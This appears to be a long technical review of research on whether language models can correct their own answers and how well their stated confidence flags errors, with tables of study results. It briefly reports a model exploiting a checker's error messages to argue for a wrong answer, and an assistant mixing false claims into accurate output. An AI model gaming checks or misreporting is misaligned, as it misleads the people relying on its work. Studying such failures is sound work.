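Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the percentage drop in its correction rate when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because ordinary chat examples rarely show writers correcting their own mistakes, while examples written by reasoning models often do.

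A revision pass is a new request, so it more closely resembles the condition with the error in the user's message. However, the planted errors were mostly not the model's own. When Tsui placed errors that the models had made themselves in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. At 95% accuracy, a pass with a fix rate in that range would have to break fewer than 0.2–0.6% of the right answers to improve accuracy. The blind spot is therefore only part of the explanation, and the model may not know how to fix many of the remaining errors.

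Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that this becomes more common as models improve. According to the error-depth hypothesis, weaker models make many calculation errors, which they can catch on a second look, while stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of them come from misunderstanding the problem. Li gave 500 of the harder GSM8K problems to three older models and asked each to check its wrong answers. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%), but DeepSeek-Chat, which was much more accurate, fixed only 5 of 30 (17%). Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

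The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true fix rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and the models classified their own errors. Li also tested only wrong answers, so the study did not measure a break rate. The formula still gives the number of broken answers that would have cancelled the gains from a pass over all 500 answers. That number was 5 of 470 right answers for DeepSeek and 45 of 332 for GPT-3.5, so the stronger model had a much harder task.

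Li tested whether models fix more errors when they first locate them, by asking each model to name the faulty step and then giving it that step as a hint. The hints lowered GPT-3.5's fix rate from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's number of fixes rose from 5 to 8. A likely reason for the losses is that the models often named the wrong step and then focused on it. Finding errors and fixing them also appeared to be fairly separate abilities. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it fixed 29% when asked to check and correct them. It may have fixed some by solving the problem again, in which case a fresh sample could have worked as well.

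### Models that already check themselves

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) reports the best-known negative result on self-correction. According to the summary in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026), models without external feedback did not improve their own reasoning and sometimes became less accurate. The result doesn't show that current reasoning models can't correct themselves, because they came later and learn to question and revise their work before replying. But since they already do this, a separate check may have fewer errors left to fix.

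In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched the solutions of 37 open models on nine benchmarks for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also gained almost nothing from judging their own finished solutions. This fits the idea that a second check repeats work the model has already done, though counting phrases doesn't measure how careful the checking was.

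Chatterjee's crossword experiment suggests the same for more recent models. When the draft answer and the instruction to revise it were removed from the prompt, accuracy was 0.3 points higher on Gemini and 0.3 points lower on Claude, counting only clues that both versions completed. The experiment tested revision within a single reply, not in a separate call with a fresh prompt. Prajapati and Mohite, and separately Li, tested separate revision passes, but they used small or older models. Their results therefore give little guidance on how often a frontier reasoning model would correct its own errors or introduce new ones.

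Zhang and Shrestha's results allow an indirect comparison of hidden reasoning and a separate check. With reasoning turned off, the open model Qwen3-8B solved 414 of 500 maths problems, and having it review its own answers changed that total by only two. With reasoning turned on, it solved 482. Reasoning can use many more tokens than one extra call, so the comparison doesn't control for token use. Still, if a pipeline runs a model with reasoning turned off, it makes sense to test turning it on before adding a revision pass.

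### What else the same tokens could buy

Even if a self-evaluation pass improves accuracy, another use of the same money might improve it more. Zhang and Shrestha compared several ways of using a second call, testing 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on questions in maths, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. Reasoning was off in the main tests. In a smaller test, having a model use a second call to review its own answers barely changed accuracy. Qwen3-8B got 783 of 1,000 maths questions right before self-review and 788 after. In four further tests of 500 questions each, the number of right answers rose or fell by two to five.

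A common alternative is to have a different model review the answer. In their main experiment, Zhang and Shrestha had one model answer and another read the answer and return the final version. They tested 48 pairs of models in both directions, 96 combinations in all. On maths, Qwen3-8B was more accurate answering alone than reviewing answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The reviewed answers were 33.2 points more accurate than Llama's, but Qwen3-8B's own answers were another 6.4 points more accurate and took one call instead of two.

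Zhang and Shrestha call this capability transfer, meaning that a stronger reviewer supplies answers it could have given by itself. They count a review as successful verification only if it beats the stronger of the two models working alone. Only 9 of the 96 combinations did, all in maths or knowledge, and the weaker model was the reviewer in eight of the nine. These reviews succeeded mainly by leaving right answers alone, which is consistent with the fix-and-break formula. Among pairs of similar ability, the successful reviewers kept 92% of the answers that only the first model could get right, while the harmful ones kept 72%.

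The failures happened mainly because reviewers followed the answers they read. One question asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, which amounts to counting the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 11 by itself, but after reading Llama's solution it copied the incomplete list and answered 10. Across all the pairs, when the reviewer could solve a question alone but the first model could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time with a stronger reviewer and 17% with a weaker one.

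Asking the reviewer to commit to its own answer first didn't help, because the other model's solution was already in the prompt. In four combinations, reviewers kept 55% of these right answers with that wording, compared with 61% with the original. Getting an independent second opinion requires a call that doesn't include the first answer.

Choosing between two independent answers worked better. Both models answered the question, and a small classifier picked one answer using features such as token probabilities and answer length. The table compares each method with a single call to the stronger model, averaged over the 48 pairs. Zhang and Shrestha estimated cost by multiplying each model's size by the number of tokens it processed. The last column counts each output token four times, which is closer to the five-to-one ratio of output to input prices at Anthropic and OpenAI.

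| Use of a second model | Change in accuracy | Relative cost | Relative cost, output counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Weaker model reviews stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Classifier chooses between two answers | +1.2 points | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The classifier's advantage depends on having labelled questions from the same task, because it has to learn which signals go with right answers. Picking the answer with the higher average token probability, which needs no labels, scored 3.7 points below using the stronger model alone. The trained classifier achieved only about 15% of the gain that a perfect choice would have produced. For a team without labels, this study suggests that the safest option is to call the better model once, although finding out which model is better also takes some labelled questions.

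Frontier models may review better than these small open ones, but a result that Zhang and Shrestha cite suggests that it still matters to compare the reviewed work with the reviewer's own. Zuodong Xiang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude review programs written by OpenAI's Codex. The pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude working alone scored 91.4%.

### Rejecting answers instead of rewriting them

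A checker can also do less than a full revision. It can accept or reject an answer and leave the model to try again from scratch. Lu and colleagues studied this arrangement and defined the gain as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share w of wrong ones, then:

gain = at ÷ (at + (1 − a)w) − a

Checking and retrying raises accuracy whenever the checker accepts a larger share of right answers (t) than of wrong ones (w), however accurate the first answers are. If 95% of first answers are right, a checker that accepts 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 96.9% in principle. Wrongly rejecting a right answer leads to a retry, which will often be right too. In a revision pass, the rewritten answer replaces the first one, so a right answer that is changed to a wrong one doesn't get a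 retry.

The formula assumes the pipeline can retry until the checker accepts an answer, so it gives an upper limit, not a result for a fixed budget. It also assumes that errors vary from run to run, so a retry can produce a different answer. In tests with up to ten attempts, Lu and colleagues found that the formula predicted fairly well which pairs of models would gain most.

Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own work. More accurate models more often accepted wrong answers, both their own and those of related models. Checkers from a different model family brought the largest gains, especially when their solutions looked least like those of the model they were checking. This seems to conflict with Zhang and Shrestha's finding that a second model rarely helps, but their reviewers could rewrite the answer, and the two studies used different baselines. Lu and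 colleagues measured the gain over the model that wrote the answer, so some of it could come from a stronger checker that would have done better alone.

Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A filled Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, but checking a date or a definition takes about the same knowledge as recalling it. Reading a figure off an invoice is probably closer to the factual questions, since checking the figure means finding the same line again.

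An alternative to checking is to take more samples and accept the most common answer. Zhang and Shrestha cite a study by Nishad Singhi and colleagues (2025) in which checks with written reasoning needed up to eight times as much computation as a majority vote to match its accuracy. Checking compares better when more computation is available. Zhang and Shrestha also describe a study by Shalev Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) in which several weak checkers together improved a stronger model's results by choosing among its samples, and did better than majority voting when given enough computation.

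### Checks that bring in new evidence

The strongest evidence for checking comes from steps that give the model new information. In Darmok, each solved clue supplies letters for the clues that cross it. The system sends unsolved clues back to the models with these letters and, if 100 or fewer words fit the pattern, a list of those words. The retry solved 63 of 71 test clues that had failed on the first attempt, or 89%. That is far above the fix rates in Li's study or in Prajapati and Mohite's GSM8K test. Without these retries, the full system would have solved 448 of the 463 test clues instead of 461.

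Even with good evidence, retries lost some answers that were already right. When Chatterjee sent 307 correctly solved clues back with lists of possible words, the models kept the right answer only 88–95% of the time. Darmok therefore retries only clues that are still open, and it removes an accepted answer on later evidence only if crossing words contradict that answer.

When a model writes code, tests can similarly protect right answers. Prajapati and Mohite's harmful prompt fixed four of the eight wrong programs but lowered accuracy to 66.5% because it also broke programs that worked. If the pipeline had run the benchmark's tests first and revised only the programs that failed, the same four fixes would have raised accuracy to 97.6%. Real pipelines seldom have tests as complete as a benchmark's, and a wrong program that passes incomplete tests would not be revised.

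A program can be a poor checker. Chatterjee examined an earlier crossword system by Andrews and Witteveen, in which a model writes a short Python proof that an answer fits the clue. On 200 clues, choosing the answer with the most successful proofs solved 28, while choosing the most frequent answer from the same samples, without using proofs, solved 56. Combining the two methods also solved 56, though on a separate set of 200 clues it raised accuracy from 25.5% to 32.5%. In Chatterjee's own small trial, the checker rejected all five answers, including the right ones. Its error messages showed which abbreviations it would accept, and the model used one of those abbreviations to build a better argument for a wrong answer.

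A pipeline that extracts the total, deposit and amount due from an invoice can check them by subtraction. In the earlier example, the total of 1,500.00 minus the deposit of 300.00 should equal the amount due. If the model gives 1,500.00 as the amount due, the check fails and exposes the error without using any more tokens. But if the model also overlooks the deposit and records it as zero, the wrong amount passes the check.

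## How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Many outputs can't be checked with arithmetic, so the model's own score may be the only warning of an error. In tests of current models, a single stated score usually helps somewhat in telling wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Calibration varies much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE ranged from 0.025 in one test to 0.472 in another.

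### Results from current models

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports three sets of results for several models. The stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had AUROCs of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.67, and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.75. Sonnet was better calibrated in all three sets. But in the third, Gemini's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, even though its calibration error (ECE) was about twice as high (0.159 against 0.075). Gemini's scores are therefore more useful for finding errors in that set, and rescaling could fix their calibration.

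ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover physical scenarios, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The results include the Brier score and ECE but not AUROC. The Brier score still contains some information about ranking, once we allow for accuracy. A constant score equal to a model's accuracy a would have a Brier score of a × (1 − a). The table compares this constant with the actual results for six of the models, and for a volunteer who had one minute per question and internet access.

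| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
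| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, but Opus improved on its constant-confidence baseline by about twice as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Opus partly by answering more questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence did no better than a constant, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer model, did much worse.

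The mix of questions probably makes the better models look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than they are. Nearly all of them did well on the arithmetic, and no model can do well on the kiosk, so a model gains a lot just by stating more confidence on the arithmetic. An invoice pipeline uses the same question for every document, so a model gains less this way.

Newer models can still state nearly the same confidence for every answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In a quiz on images of charts and tables, both models got 97.1% of answers right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, so it looked almost perfectly calibrated, while Fable 5's was 89.3%. In a harder test, the models used search and programming tools to answer 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times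 each. Even with only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 82.9% while its average confidence was 98.5%, which shows that it had looked well calibrated on the quiz only because the quiz was easy.

| Model and folder contents | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 89.4% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5, all documents | 77.9% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
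| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 82.9% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all documents | 78.9% | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The ECE and AUROC figures in this table are calculated from Sánchez's counts for four bands of confidence. Scores in the same band count as ties, so differences within a band could change the figures. Each row also has only 13 to 26 wrong answers. Sánchez found that the grading program had rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is somewhat smaller. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

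### Asking before or after the answer

Kale compared confidence scores given before and after answering, and found that the task matters a lot. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. One call asked the model to answer with step-by-step reasoning and didn't mention confidence. A separate call then showed the model the question and its answer, and asked for the post-answer score.

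| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

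AUROC rose most for Claude on mathematics. Its confidence scores before answering were no better than guessing at separating questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its scores after answering had an AUROC of 0.791. Of the six AUROC changes, only this one has 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. On trivia, seeing the answer made little difference, perhaps because recalling a fact leaves no working to examine.

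On logic, Claude's later scores were worse on both measures. Kale suggests that writing out a chain of reasoning can create false certainty. Another possible explanation is that the study's 450-token cap cut some replies short, since a logic puzzle can easily take more than that to work through. A reply that stopped before its conclusion would probably count as wrong, and the model would then have to rate an unfinished solution.

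Some of these confidence scores can't be taken at face value. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% results in a Brier score of 0.25. The confidence scores given after the answer did worse than that on logic for both models (0.313 for GPT-5.4 and 0.456 for Claude) and on mathematics for GPT-5.4 (0.330). Yet the same confidence scores had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.75, so a pipeline could still use them to decide which answers to check first.

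Two annotators also sorted 200 of the wrong answers by type of error. Answers with invented facts or misused theorems had the highest average confidence (84% before answering and 76% after), and those with reasoning mistakes had the lowest. A threshold on stated confidence will therefore tend to let fabrications through, and in many pipelines those are the errors that matter most. The change between the two scores did not distinguish the types of error, so there is little reason to collect both for that purpose.

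### Whether longer reasoning helps

Kale's cap on reply length rules out any test of long reasoning, but two 2025 studies of open models test it directly. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. On six sets of questions, the reasoning models had better calibration and ranking in 33 of 36 comparisons.

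Better answers don't fully explain the gain. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of the GLM-4 model was right less often than the chat version (57% against 64%), but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643). The count of 33 needs some caution because the main tables give results identical to three decimal places for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. This is probably a copying error, and it puts up to six of the comparisons in doubt.

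The three exceptions all involved multiple-choice questions, where the chat models had a higher AUROC. They usually stated 95% confidence, but dropped to 85% when the answer they had worked out wasn't among the options and they had to pick the nearest one. The missing answer was evidence of a mistake, much as figures that don't add up are on an invoice.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the general improvement to the reasoning process. When they interrupted the reasoning models at different points and asked for a confidence score, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. Chat models showed no such trend. Removing the passages in which a model considers alternatives or backtracks made calibration worse. Prompting a model to reason about its own confidence helped much less, so a longer confidence prompt is unlikely to substitute for more work on the problem.

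Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also found large gains on hard mathematics and science. On competition mathematics, ECE was 0.570 for the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and 0.136 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1's accuracy was 45 points higher, about as much as the ECE fell, so most of the better calibration probably came from better answers at a similar level of confidence. The rise in AUROC from 0.798 to 0.942 is stronger evidence that R1's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

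Results were different for obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which the smaller models were right only 5–7% of the time, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of reasoning worsened its ECE from 0.623 to 0.702 and left its AUROC at about 0.61. The training also reduced how often the model declined to answer, from 2,492 times for the chat version to 76 for the reasoning version across two factual test sets. The reasoning version was right on only 3.7% of the extra questions it attempted. A pipeline that switches to such a model loses a useful warning, because the chat version had been declining the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

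Yoon and colleagues tested the same Qwen model and its reasoning version on factual questions and found that reasoning helped. Their questions were much easier: about 70% of answers were right on one set and 50% on the other. Reasoning may help a model judge facts it partly knows but not facts it never learned.

In Zeng and colleagues' results, very long reasoning did not improve calibration further. Calibration error (ECE) stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly in the smaller models. It stayed low in DeepSeek-R1, whose stated confidence fell more sharply on long chains. In all the models, longer chains tended to be less accurate, so an unusually long chain is itself weak evidence of a wrong answer.

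The benefit looks smaller on a newer model. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, with standard deviations between runs of 0.006 to 0.016. ECE was between 0.067 and 0.078, with no clear difference between settings. Raising the effort from low to standard may help a little, but raising it further had no measurable effect and would use more tokens.

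### Why the scores run high

One explanation for overconfidence is that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were in it. The answer appeared either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Across six open models, confidence stated as a percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the model's reply. When the models chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. The differences for GPT-5.2 were smaller, at 11 and 22 points respectively.

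The models were asked about all four options for each question. Only one option can be right, so the four scores should add up to 100%. Depending on the format, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's, so the models were overconfident in both cases. Much of the problem comes from training to follow instructions, which raised ECE by 0.131 on average when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared token probabilities in the base and chat models. The chat format added only another 0.027.

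These results suggest an easy change to follow-up calls, which is to present the answer as something the user proposed. For percentage scores, this lowered ECE by 0.179 on average in the open models and by 0.087 in GPT-5.2. The study didn't measure AUROC, so the change may not make the scores more useful for finding errors. Tsui found a similar effect of placement in tests of self-correction.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and stated their confidence. In a later step that the first prompts hadn't mentioned, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". The earlier confidence score predicted this choice better than it predicted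 correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. Token probability predicted both outcomes about equally well.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were a genuine estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%. Its scores predict perfectly whether it will answer, but they can't predict correctness perfectly, because some of the answers rated 80% will be wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the four non-reasoning models' scores that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model would answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

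This argument assumes that token probability is a good measure of the evidence for an answer. It is weaker for the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons. Activations in Gemma 4, an open model from Google, give the argument some support. Just after an answer, before any prompt had mentioned the later choice, they predicted that choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

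In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for separate traces of accuracy and confidence in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, and their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). The model's activations thus contained usable information about its chance of success, but its stated confidence reflected little of it.

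Asking for a score and a solution in the same prompt made the mismatch worse. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions partly opposed each other. Miao and Ungar conclude that reasoning interferes with the model's estimate of its confidence. But their joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence against asking for confidence before the answer than against reasoning. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, reasoning before giving the score improved calibration.

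Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to adjust each model's activations while it stated its confidence. On mathematics, this reduced ECE from a range of 0.149–0.360 to 0.033–0.107. The method needs a set of labelled questions and access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on a closed model behind an API. Simple rescaling would also have lowered ECE, and they don't report whether the adjusted scores are better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

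### Local knowledge and African languages

Translation alone had little effect on the calibration of the two models in Kale's study. When the trivia, mathematics and logic questions appeared in Marathi, a language of western India, ECE changed by between −0.016 and +0.051. Calibration was worse on 201 questions about local events, which native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. For confidence stated after answering, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.287 on these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.255, compared with 0.194 and 0.077 on English trivia.

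The drop in ranking was less consistent across models. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.703 on English trivia to 0.616 on the local questions, while GPT-5.4's fell only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.579. Kale notes that the two sets of questions differ in more than locality, so the comparison can't show that local knowledge is the cause. But it suggests that a good calibration result on well-known facts may not carry over to a company's own suppliers, products or procedures.

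The gap between languages is much larger in smaller open models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the African languages, stated confidence was also worse calibrated than token probability (ECE of 0.561 against 0.429), though the two were about equal in English.

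The gap is hard to interpret because the models were only about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the difference in AUROC for stated confidence shrank from 0.173 to about 0.03, because the models also judged their answers to hard English questions poorly. Matching questions by their difficulty in English left most of the gap in place, but the models still got more of the African-language versions wrong. Stated confidence may therefore be a weak signal in those languages because the questions are harder for the models there. Either way, the scores help a pipeline least in the languages where the models make the most errors.

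Grimbly also calculated coverage, the share of answers in the African languages that a pipeline could accept without exceeding the model's English error rate. Ranking answers by token probability, which worked better than stated confidence, gave a coverage of only 7.6%, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have given 50.8%. Rescaling the scores for each language cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left coverage unchanged. Machine translation of the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and the AUROC of token probability by 0.06 in the models below 32 billion parameters.

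### Long answers and agent tasks

Most of the evidence on stated confidence comes from short answers with a single right value. A score for a longer answer is harder to interpret. Suppose a pipeline extracts 20 values from each invoice, and each value independently has a 98% chance of being right. All 20 will be right on only 67% of invoices. A score of 98% would be well calibrated for a single value but far too high for the whole record, so the prompt needs to specify whether the score is for each value or for the whole record.

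A long answer can also contain both correct and incorrect parts. Sánchez used Claude Fable 5 as an assistant while writing the paper. In several replies, the model gave accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone. A single score for an answer like this can't show a reviewer which part is wrong. One incident doesn't establish how often models mix true and false claims in this way.

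Agent tasks add another source of error, because the model may never find the document it needs. In Sánchez's test with the full folder, six models from different companies stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers, and below 50% for only 9%. Provisional corrections to the grading lowered the 72% to about 50%. The high confidence is understandable, because an outdated version of a fund's rules can seem to settle a question if the model never opens the current version.

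Low scores were more informative, at least from Fable 5. It rated six answers below 60%, and five of them were wrong. Of the 81 answers it rated at 90% or more, nine were wrong. But sending only the answers below 60% for review would have caught five of the 23 scored wrong answers.

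## Which confidence signal gives the most for the same spending

A single stated confidence score costs little, but its AUROC is usually only 0.6 to 0.8. A team that can spend more might do better with a second sample or a judging pass. A team that runs its own model can also use internal signals, which add almost nothing to the cost of each call.

Three studies from 2026 compared several signals on the same answers. Del and colleagues gave exam questions to reasoning models. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) scored the individual claims in longer answers. The table shows the AUROCs from these studies and how much each signal would add to the cost of the plain call in the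 invoice example, without reasoning and with 3,000 reasoning tokens per answer.

| Signal | Added cost, no reasoning | Added cost, with reasoning | AUROC, science questions | AUROC, classification | AUROC, claims in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0% | 0% | – | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 5% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated digits weighted by token probability | 5% | 1% | – | 0.67 | – |
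| P(True) | 55% | 8% | – | – | 0.53 |
| Separate judging pass | 56% | 25–111% | 0.01 below stated confidence | – | – |
| Agreement, two samples | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | – | – |
| Agreement, four or more samples | 300% or more | 300% or more | 0.76 (eight samples) | 0.57 (four) | 0.81 (ten) |
| Agreement and stated confidence, two samples | 109% | 101% | 0.80 | – | – |
| Trained probe on internal states | Under 3% more time | Under 3% more time | – | – | 0.94 |

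The AUROCs are comparable only within a column, because the models and tasks differ between columns. No signal that needs just one answer and no training has a much higher AUROC than stated confidence. The larger gains come from adding a second sample or training a probe.

### A second sample

Del and colleagues tested three open models on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. The models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and ranged from 8 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers drew ten samples for each question, each with a stated confidence score, and then calculated AUROC for random subsets of different sizes.

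| Task area and signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics, agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics, both | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science, stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Science, agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Science, both | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
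| Humanities, stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities, agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities, both | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, two samples with both signals did better than eight samples with either signal alone. The rule for combining them is a simple average:

combined score = ½ × agreement score + ½ × mean stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer

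Suppose two runs on the invoice both return 1,200.00, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. The agreement score is 1.0 and the mean confidence is 0.85, so the combined score is 0.925. If the second run returns 1,500.00 instead, the answers tie and the rule picks one at random. If it picks 1,200.00, the agreement score is 0.5, the confidence is 0.9, and the combined score is 0.70.

With two samples, a disagreement therefore lowers the combined score as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence would. Since models rarely state confidence below 50%, the rule in effect ranks answers the samples agree on above those they disagree on, then orders each group by stated confidence. If every stated score lies between 0.8 and 1.0, any weight on agreement from 0.29 to just under 1 produces the same order. This may explain why Del and colleagues found that AUROC barely changed with the weights unless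 one signal was left out entirely.

Doubling the cost raised AUROC by 0.064 in science and the humanities and by 0.129 in mathematics. On average, the chosen answer is still only as accurate as a single sample, because the rule picks one at random when the two samples disagree.

Most pipelines would probably gain less than the mathematics results suggest. One of the three mathematics tasks was a set of 60 competition problems, on which AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895 with wide margins of error. The average gain on the other two was 0.079, much closer to the gains outside mathematics. In law, agreement was also a better signal than stated confidence. A single stated score had an AUROC of only 0.574, and combining two samples raised it to 0.654, but agreement among eight samples reached 0.668.

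Adding samples beyond the second helps much less. Going from two to eight quadruples the cost and adds about 0.02 in science and the humanities. Del and colleagues found that the two signals ranked answers quite differently with few samples and more alike as the number grew, which helps explain why the early gain is the largest.

The judging pass was a poor use of the same money. Del and colleagues tried three wordings for a judge that read the whole reasoning trace and three for a score given with the answer. The best judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the best score given with the answer in mathematics (0.738 against 0.732) and the humanities (0.718 against 0.714), but a slightly lower one in science (0.764 against 0.772). A judge that looked for hedging language did worst in all three areas.

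The study didn't include frontier models, which many pipelines use, so the size of the gain may differ for them. Like any agreement score, one based on a second sample can't detect an error that the model makes on every run.

### More information from the same reply

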